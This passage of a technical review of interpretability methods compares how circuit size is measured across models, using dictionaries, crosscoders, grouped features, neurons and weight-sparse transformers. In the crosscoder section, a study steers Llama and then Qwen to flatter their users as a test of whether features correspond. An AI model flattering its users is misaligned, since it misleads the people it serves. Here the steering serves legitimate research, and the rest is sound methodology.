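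Training the dictionaries takes most of the compute in this design. Three widths, three L0 values and two runs come to 18 dictionaries per model. If each needs as much compute as the examples that Ameisen and colleagues give, all 18 would take about 3,800 GPU hours for Gemma 2 2B and 69,000 for Gemma 2 9B. Tracing circuits takes far less. Hanna and Ameisen's experiments on the Qwen3 models took around one day on a single large GPU. Training may also need fewer GPU hours than estimated here, because Zhuo and colleagues made each training step 2.9 times as fast by taking advantage of a fixed L0.

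### Counting bits instead of nodes

A node count treats every feature as equally easy to describe, whether it comes from a dictionary of a thousand features or a million. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposes measuring an explanation by its description length, which is the number of bits needed to send a model's activations to someone else to within an agreed error. These bits encode which features are active, how strongly, and the decoder needed to turn them back into activations.

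For one token, the active features take at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits, where *D* is the dictionary's width. Naming one feature takes $\log_2 D$ bits, and giving its strength takes *B*. A GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 features and an L0 of 65 needs 1,405 bits per token when *B* is 7. Sending the 768 numbers in the activation vector directly would take 5,376 bits.

At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one feature for every possible text of 128 tokens. The paper gives a description length of 13,993 bits, but it multiplies *B* by $\log_2 D$ to get this, and the formula actually gives about 2,006. The ordinary dictionary still has the shortest description, although it captures only 93% of the variance and the other two methods capture all of it.

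Description length also gives a rule for when splitting is worthwhile. Suppose two concepts are each present on 10% of tokens. A dictionary can have one feature for each concept, or it can have three features, with one for tokens that have both concepts and one for each concept alone. Using three always lowers L0. But if the concepts occur independently, encoding which features are active takes 0.95 bits per token with three features and 0.94 with two, so splitting isn't worthwhile. If the concepts appear together on 8% of tokens, the three features take only 0.69 bits, so splitting is worthwhile.

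Ayonrinde and colleagues choose a dictionary by fixing a tolerance for error, training several dictionaries that meet it and keeping the one with the shortest description. On images of handwritten digits, the chosen dictionary had features that resembled pen strokes. Sparser dictionaries had features that looked like whole digits, and denser ones had small fragments. The same procedure could select a width for each of two language models, but digits are a much simpler test, and researchers comparing the models would still have to decide what counts as equal error.

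For the Qwen3 dictionaries, the number of bits needed to name a feature hardly depends on model size. Picking out one of 163,840 features in one of 28 layers takes about 22.1 bits, and with 40 layers it takes about 22.6. Under the formula, width generally has little effect on description length, because doubling it adds only one bit per active feature. For the Qwen3-8B dictionary with 360 active features per token, doubling the width would lengthen the description by about 4%, while doubling L0 would double its length.

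A reader also has to learn what each feature means, which corresponds to sending the decoder. Ayonrinde and colleagues mostly leave out the bits this takes, because the decoder is sent only once and its share of the total becomes negligible over a large dataset. Circuit studies use much less data. At 8 bits per number, the GPT-2 decoder would take about 154 million bits, as many as the active features for 109,000 tokens, while a study with a hundred 20-token prompts has only 2,000 tokens.

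People don't need the whole decoder to understand a circuit, but they do need an explanation of every distinct feature in it. As an invented example, suppose two models each have 50 feature nodes per prompt on 100 prompts. The smaller model reuses 300 distinct features, while the larger one uses 1,500. If explaining a feature takes 200 bits and giving its strength takes 7, the totals are:

| Bits needed | Smaller model, 28 layers | Larger model, 40 layers |
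|---|---|---|
| To name 5,000 nodes and give their strengths | 146,000 | 148,000 |
| To explain the distinct features | 60,000 | 300,000 |
| Total | 206,000 | 448,000 |

The per-prompt counts are identical, but the larger model's circuits take more than twice as many bits to describe. This result depends heavily on how many bits it takes to explain each feature, which nobody has measured. At 20 bits per feature, the totals would be 152,000 and 178,000. The number of distinct features also rises when features split, so a comparison in bits still needs several dictionaries per model.

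### Dictionaries trained on two models at once

A crosscoder learns one set of features for both models, so there are no separate dictionaries to match, and the dictionary width and L0 are the same for both. Each feature has a single activation on a given text but a separate decoder vector for each model, which allows the models' activation vectors to have different dimensions. A feature whose decoder vectors have large norms for both models counts as shared, and one with a large norm for only one model appears to be specific to that model.

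Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained the first crosscoders on models with different architectures. One compared the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B using 131,072 features. To test whether the shared features corresponded, they took a direction that makes Llama flatter its user and used those features to translate it into Qwen's activations. The translated direction made Qwen flatter its user in a very similar way. This is encouraging evidence that the features correspond, though the two models are about the same size.

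The number of model-specific features is less reliable. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. A crosscoder with an ordinary sparsity penalty found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most of them were also present in some form in the base model. The penalty for each feature is its activation times the combined length of its two decoder vectors, and this causes two kinds of mistake.

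If a concept contributes less in one model, the penalty can shrink that model's decoder vector to zero even though the concept is still there. In a comparison of sizes, this could make a large model seem to have features that the small one lacks. The penalty also doesn't discourage duplicates. A shared feature with activation 1 and decoder vectors of length 1 has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, and two separate features, one for each model, have the same total penalty, so the same concept can be counted twice. Minder and colleagues found that a crosscoder trained with BatchTopK largely avoided both problems at the same L0 of 100.

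BatchTopK doesn't remove every bias. Jiralerspong and Bricken found that crosscoders tend to favour shared features and learn model-specific ones later in training, because shared features reduce the error for both models at once. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports that the standard method overestimates how much two models share when their activations differ substantially. It compared a conventional model with one that uses only part of its network for each token, and found no clear division between shared and model-specific features. A small and a large model may differ enough to cause the same problem.

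Jiralerspong and Bricken reserve part of the dictionary for each model. In a simulation with known concepts, this recovered more model-specific concepts but also produced more false positives. The method can't show how many extra features a larger model has, because the researchers decide in advance how many features to reserve. With ordinary crosscoders, a control can help. *ChronoLens* accepts that a crosscoder has found real differences only if it has at least twice as many specific features as a null version.

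These crosscoders take activations from one layer of each model, so they don't produce circuits. To count circuit nodes with shared features, researchers would need crosscoders throughout both models, and would first have to decide which layers to pair when one model has 28 and the other has 40.

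## Counting groups of features or neurons instead

Researchers can also reduce the effect of dictionary width by counting neurons or groups of related features instead of individual features. If they count groups (supernodes), splitting one feature into three need not change the total. Building circuits from the model's own neurons requires no dictionary. But the number of groups depends on how similar features must be to share a group, and larger models have more neurons.

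### Groups made by hand

So far, people have made most supernodes by reading a graph. On Neuronpedia, a hand-made graph for Gemma-2 2B uses 21 features in five supernodes to show how the model gets from Dallas to Austin. If a wider dictionary split the "Texas" features into more specific ones, a careful reader would probably put them all in the "Texas" group, and the number of supernodes would stay at five.

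However, the reader decides what counts as one concept, and usually has an explanation in mind already. Someone who expects the steps Dallas, Texas and Austin will look for features that fit them. The number of groups may then reflect the expected explanation more than the graph.

Grouping by hand is also slow. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, cite an estimate of about two hours per prompt for an experienced reader. At that rate, 100 prompts in each of two models would take 400 hours, even with one dictionary per model.

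### Grouping by responses to other prompts

Birardi and Paulo automated the work. A language model picks out the main concepts in a prompt and writes four or five similarly structured prompts about them, called probes. The method records where each feature fires on the probes and uses fixed thresholds to give it one of four roles. Some features fire on one word, some on a family of related words, and some diffusely across the text. Others fire on words such as "is" or "the" just before a concept appears, which suggests that they help the model say it. Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

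Probes can show a feature's role when a single prompt leaves it unclear. On the Dallas prompt, one feature fires on "is" and might only be responding to that word. On the probes, it also fires on "the" and "as", typically just before "capital", so the method labels it "say capital".

The pruned Dallas graph, built with a cross-layer transcoder of about 2.5 million features, had 1,182 features. The method placed 458 of them in eight supernodes, and only those 458 receive credit in the scores below.

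| Grouping | Features used | Supernodes | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 21 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Automatic | 458 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.53 |

The automatic graph has more groups but also explains more, so the two counts don't cover the same amount of computation. It still leaves 724 features ungrouped.

This method would undo some splitting. If a "Texas" feature split into several features that all fire most strongly on "Texas" in the probes, they would get the same name and count once. But a feature that responds to Texas only in sports reports might not fire on any probe, and another might fall just across a threshold and get a different role. The names come from words in the probes, so the choice of probes also limits the number of possible groups. Using four roles is also a choice, since a further analysis in the paper found finer structure among the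 features.

To test the groups, the researchers suppressed the features for one state and boosted those for another. With Texas as the target, the automatic groups changed the model's answer to Austin for 40 of the other 49 states, and the hand-made groups did so for 38. Random features never worked, and choosing features by influence alone worked for at most six states. Success in other domains ranged from 78% for naming the author of a character's book to 19% for naming a painter.

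This is good evidence that the groups correspond to concepts the model uses, although a swap counted as a success if any of seven combinations of groups worked. It doesn't show how many groups there should be, because the five hand-made groups did about as well as the eight automatic ones.

### What a similarity threshold does to the count

A simpler way to form groups is to compare the directions that features write. Suppose a dictionary has tiled a circle with evenly spaced features, as in the simulations of continuous concepts described earlier. A researcher puts features in the same group only if every pair in the group has a cosine similarity above a threshold. The smallest possible number of groups is then:

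| Features on the circle | Threshold of 0.7 | Threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 8 groups | 12 groups |
| 360 | 8 groups | 14 groups |

Using ten times as many features hardly changes the number of groups, and comparing dictionaries requires this stability. However, raising the threshold changes the number by half or more. Repeatedly merging any two neighbours above the threshold would put the whole circle in one group. None of these counts is wrong, because it isn't clear whether a continuous concept should count as one thing or several.

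The same threshold may not suit both models in a comparison, just as Leask and colleagues needed different cut-offs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2. Reporting the number of groups over a range of thresholds would at least show whether the ranking of the two models depends on the threshold.

### Dictionaries with general and specific features

Grouping repairs a dictionary after training. A Matryoshka dictionary, named after the Russian nesting dolls, instead keeps general features from disappearing in the first place. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several dictionaries of increasing size at once, each containing all the smaller ones. Apart from an auxiliary term, the loss is

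$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first *m* features alone and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of sizes. The first few hundred features, for example, have to reconstruct every activation as well as they can without help from the rest. This favours general features at the start of the dictionary and leaves the later ones free to specialise.

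The earlier example of feature absorption shows why this helps. There, the "starts with S" feature fired on "short" at a strength of 1 − δ, and the "short" feature made up the difference, so absorption cost nothing in accuracy. Now suppose that only the larger dictionary contains the "short" feature. The smaller one has to reconstruct $u_1 + u_2$ but produces only $(1-\delta)u_1$, which gives a squared error of

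$$\lVert \delta u_1 + u_2 \rVert^2 = \delta^2 + 1.$$

The 1 is unavoidable because the small dictionary has no feature for "short", but absorption now adds the δ². Absorption still reduces a sparsity penalty with coefficient λ by λδ, so with a small λ the best value of δ is λ/2, compared with 1 without the nested loss.

In a simulation with known concepts, Bussmann and colleagues found that an ordinary dictionary's general features stopped firing when the specific ones fired, while a Matryoshka dictionary's general features stayed active. On Gemma-2 2B, with 40 active features per token, the Matryoshka dictionary had much less absorption than the ordinary one but a slightly higher replacement error.

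Even with such a dictionary, splitting still affects a plain node count. A circuit for "short" would have two nodes, one general and one specific, instead of the one that full absorption leaves. The consensus count for words starting with S would include the general feature again, but the union count would still include every word-specific feature.

Researchers could avoid this by counting only, say, the first 2,000 features in each model. But those features form a narrow dictionary, so their replacement error is high. They may also be more general in a large model than in a small one, if the large model represents more concepts. And retraining the dictionary may change the features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the nested loss doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or levels of sparsity.

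### Breaking features into shared parts

Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE on the decoder vectors of another dictionary. It describes each feature as a combination of a few parts, which often resemble the features of a narrower dictionary. In the example with coloured shapes, it could describe all nine combined features with three colours and three shapes.

Counting parts would therefore undo the combining of unrelated features. A circuit for a blue square would go from one feature to two parts, and the union count for all nine shapes would go from nine to six. The method could also help with splitting, since features that split from the same parent should share a part. Any parts specific to one feature would still add to the count.

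However, the meta-SAE is itself a dictionary with its own width, sparsity and error, so a wider one could have a separate part for "blue square" and undo the benefit. The meta-SAE is also trained only on the directions that features write, so two features with similar directions would share parts even if they fire in completely different situations.

### Missing features stay missing

Grouping features can't recover anything that the dictionary misses and an error node holds instead. In the earlier example with ten causes, a dictionary that captures only six can produce at most six groups. If the dictionary approximates each missing cause with three loosely related features, grouping might do better, because someone could recognise each set of three as one concept. Even then, whatever the three features fail to reproduce stays in the error node.

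Two models with the same number of groups can therefore differ in how much of their computation those groups explain. Comparisons of group counts need to include completeness and replacement scores, just as comparisons of feature counts do.

### Neurons as nodes

An MLP's output is the sum of its neurons' activations, each multiplied by a fixed vector from the model's weights. A graph that includes every neuron therefore has no replacement error in the MLPs, and anyone who studies the model starts from the same units. The usual objection to using neurons is that they respond to unrelated concepts and that too many of them take part in each task.

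Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether neuron circuits really need more nodes. They used Llama 3.1 8B and the four sentence templates for subject-verb agreement from Marks and colleagues' work on sparse feature circuits. For each template, they ranked nodes by estimated effect on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the top *k*, and tested the circuit on 40 new pairs.

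Their main measure, faithfulness, is the share of the model's preference for the correct verb that survives when only the circuit *C* is left:

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here *m* is the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb forms, *M* is the full model, and ∅ is the model with all candidate nodes set to their average values. A perfect circuit scores 1. The researchers also removed the circuit and kept everything else, which should bring the score to 0.

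About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. These neuron circuits did about as well as circuits of the same size built from sparse autoencoders on the MLP outputs, even though the autoencoder circuits could include error nodes. Tests on Gemma-2 2B and 9B supported the result.

Two changes made the neuron circuits this small. Earlier comparisons had used the entries of the MLP's output vector, which mix the contributions of all the neurons. Using the neurons themselves made circuits about 100 times smaller. The usual way of estimating effects also averages gradients over several steps. The researchers replaced it with a method that freezes attention patterns and other nonlinear parts of the model, much as attribution graphs do, and this closed the remaining gap.

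This is strong evidence against assuming that neuron circuits must be large. But it comes from short, templated sentences and from one set of dictionaries for Llama, with an expansion ratio of 8. A circuit with few nodes can still have many edges. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness of over 80%.

They also traced the Dallas question in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The circuit had 257 neurons. They picked 23 with especially clear meanings and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations changed the model's answer as expected for every group except "state". The circuit's size is therefore 257, 23 or 6, depending on what one counts. Six is close to the five and eight supernodes found in Gemma-2 2B, but the researchers were replicating a case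 study that had already described these groups. They say that circuits still have too many neurons for people to interpret easily and that the field needs a principled way to cluster them.

### Why another study found ten times as many neurons

Li and Subramani compared the two kinds of circuit in Gemma-2 2B and got what looks like the opposite result. Averaged over six tasks, a circuit had 226 features or 2,242 neurons. Removing a circuit reduced accuracy more on its own task than on other tasks, and the gap was about 28% of the original accuracy for features and 30% for neurons. Feature circuits therefore seem to have a similar effect with a tenth as many nodes.

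The two studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the count:

| | Llama 3.1 8B study | Gemma-2 2B study |
|---|---|---|
| What the features reconstruct | MLP outputs, attention outputs or the residual stream | The residual stream |
| How nodes qualify | The top *k*, for many values of *k* | The top 10% on each prompt, then those on at least half of the prompts |
| Error nodes | Can join the circuit | Stay in the model but never count |
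| Main test | Keep only the circuit, or remove it | Remove the circuit |
| Nodes | About 200 neurons, similar for MLP-output features | 2,242 neurons or 226 features |

The rule for choosing nodes could explain the whole gap. The top 10% of neurons is taken from all 239,616 in the model, which gives about 24,000 per prompt, while the top 10% of features is taken only from those that received a score, which gives roughly 1,070 to 3,110. The neuron circuits for single prompts therefore start out about 8 to 22 times as large as the feature circuits. Li and Subramani didn't look for the smallest neuron circuit that does the same damage as 226 features. It would be fairer to compare the top 1% of neurons, about 2,400 per prompt, with the top 10% of features.

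The features also have an advantage because they describe the residual stream, which contains the output of attention and all earlier MLPs. Removing one feature can remove information from many sources, while removing a neuron removes only that neuron's contribution. On the study's prompts, the dictionaries left 6% to 53% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer, and the count of 226 features does not include this unexplained part.

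Li and Subramani consider their findings consistent with those of Arora and colleagues. Neither study shows how many neurons generally correspond to one feature.

Their results do show a problem with using neurons for consensus counts. Across five models, typically only about 4% of a prompt's neuron circuit consisted of neurons that appeared on at least half of the task's prompts. When they required neurons to appear on every prompt, the circuits were nearly empty. Researchers who count neurons instead of features therefore still have to choose between per-prompt, union and consensus counts.

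### Better outputs but worse reconstruction

A graph with every neuron is far too large to read. Gemma 3 4B has about 348,000 neurons, so a 20-token prompt would give nearly seven million nodes. In practice, researchers keep only the most active neurons, and the contributions of the omitted neurons become a new kind of error.

Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how much this matters by keeping only the 32 to 128 strongest activations in each layer. In Gemma 3 4B, this alone worked badly, with an FVU above 100%. They then trained a small correction for each layer, a linear map that adjusts the pruned output *y*:

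$$\hat{y} = Wy + b.$$

This correction let neurons match the model's predictions better than transcoders despite a higher FVU, and the result held across several model families. Adding more trained terms lowered the neurons' FVU but did not improve their match to the model's predictions. The researchers conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct has little effect on the model's behaviour.

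The comparison may favour neurons somewhat, because the correction was trained partly to match the model's predictions, which is also the measure on which neurons won. The study doesn't describe giving the published transcoders similar extra training. Still, the result weakens the case for preferring transcoder features on the basis of a low FVU.

Attribution graphs gave a more mixed result. On 30 prompts, the team compared graphs with the same number of active units per token. In the practical range of 10 to 100 units, Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. Neurons need no dictionary, and a graph with all of them would have a replacement score of 1. But a graph with only a few dozen neurons per layer can leave more of the path from input to output unexplained than a graph that uses a good transcoder.

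### Neurons with several meanings

Neurons are about as interpretable as transcoder features only at their strongest activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this by showing a language model ten text excerpts for each of two units and asking which unit another excerpt belonged to.

A neuron circuit may therefore contain nodes whose usual label doesn't fit the prompt. On a prompt about the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B used three neurons in one layer, each of which also responds to other things. Transcoder features combined two to four neurons and had a clearer meaning. Counting neurons in this case would overstate the number of concepts. In other cases it could understate the number, if one neuron carries two concepts on the same prompt.

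Neurons seem especially poor at representing specific phrases. The researchers picked the transcoder feature and the neuron in Gemma 3 4B that best detected each of 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security". The pair appeared in the strongest example for 76% of the transcoder features but for almost none of the neurons. A model might recognise "social security" through a combination of neurons, and a graph would then show several nodes with no obvious connection to the phrase.

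### Larger models have more neurons

Researchers don't choose the number of neurons, but it changes with model size. The totals below come from the layer sizes that Shabalin and Piotrowski list.

| Model | Layers | Neurons per layer | Total neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 6,912 | 180,000 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 10,240 | 348,000 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 15,360 | 737,000 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 21,504 | 1,333,000 |
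| Qwen3 1.7B | 28 | 6,144 | 172,000 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 17,408 | 696,000 |

Keeping the top 10% of neurons would make Gemma 3 27B's circuit more than seven times as large as Gemma 3 1B's on every task. Keeping only enough neurons to account for a set share of the influence avoids this automatic growth, but the larger model may still use more neurons for the same computation.

Replacing every neuron in a model with two identical copies, each with half the original's effect on the output, would double the number of nodes in the model's circuits without changing the function it computes. No real model is built this way, but a larger model has room for many neurons with overlapping roles. Its circuit for a task can therefore have more neurons because of how it implements its method, even if the method is no more complicated.

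Differences in architecture make comparisons even harder. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only a few of the available groups of neurons. Gemma 4 26B-A4B has about 92,000 neurons per layer, of which a given token can use 7,744. It therefore has about four times as many neurons per layer as Gemma 3 27B if we count them all, but about a third as many if we count only those a single token can use.

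### Models trained to have small circuits

Researchers can also train the model itself to use fewer connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while keeping most weights at zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The circuits need no dictionary. Their nodes are neurons, attention channels, and the points where a sublayer reads or writes one entry of the residual stream, and their edges are the nonzero weights between nodes.

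The OpenAI team measured circuit size on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15 when all other nodes were set to their average values, then counted its edges. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. On average, circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

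Gao and colleagues also compared models of different sizes at this fixed loss, a comparison that studies of feature circuits have not made cleanly. They kept the number of layers constant and lengthened the activation vector. When they also held the number of nonzero weights constant, larger models were more capable and had smaller circuits. In contrast, circuits of attention heads and MLPs in the Pythia models described earlier tended to grow with model size.

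The result depends on how many nonzero weights the researchers allow. Allowing more of them in a model of a given size makes the model more capable but also makes its circuits larger. If the number of nonzero weights grew along with the model, circuits might shrink or grow, depending on whether the model's size or the added weights had the stronger effect.

There is good reason to doubt that the trend would hold in ordinary models. Nothing in their training limits the number of connections, so a larger model can spread a task more widely without penalty. Individual weights also seem to behave differently. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many have a clear meaning in weight-sparse models but not in dense ones. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as equally capable ordinary models, and the OpenAI team had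 difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In more complex tasks, the weight-sparse models still spread concepts over several nodes.

The pruning method may also find circuits that the model doesn't use. In a replication on simple English stories, the LessWrong post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. But its author also pruned a model for a nonsense task, in which the word after a man's name and an action should be "is" and the word after a woman's should be "when". A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy, although the model had never learned such a rule. The corresponding real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes, or around 100 when the author set removed nodes to their averages instead of zero.

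The author blames the pruning method, not sparse training. They expect attribution graphs to be more faithful because their pruning doesn't directly minimise the task loss. One commenter suspected a similar problem in recent work on neurons but had not checked. The circuits of Arora and colleagues may be less vulnerable because the researchers rank neurons by estimated effect and don't search for the combination that gives the best result.

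Gao and colleagues have begun to connect sparse models to ordinary ones by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations before each sublayer. When they changed the sparse model's node for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a string with the other type of quotation mark. A second example, about whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. They note that each bridge amounts to a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's activations. Using bridges to count nodes in an ordinary model would therefore reintroduce a trained dictionary, with its width and replacement error.
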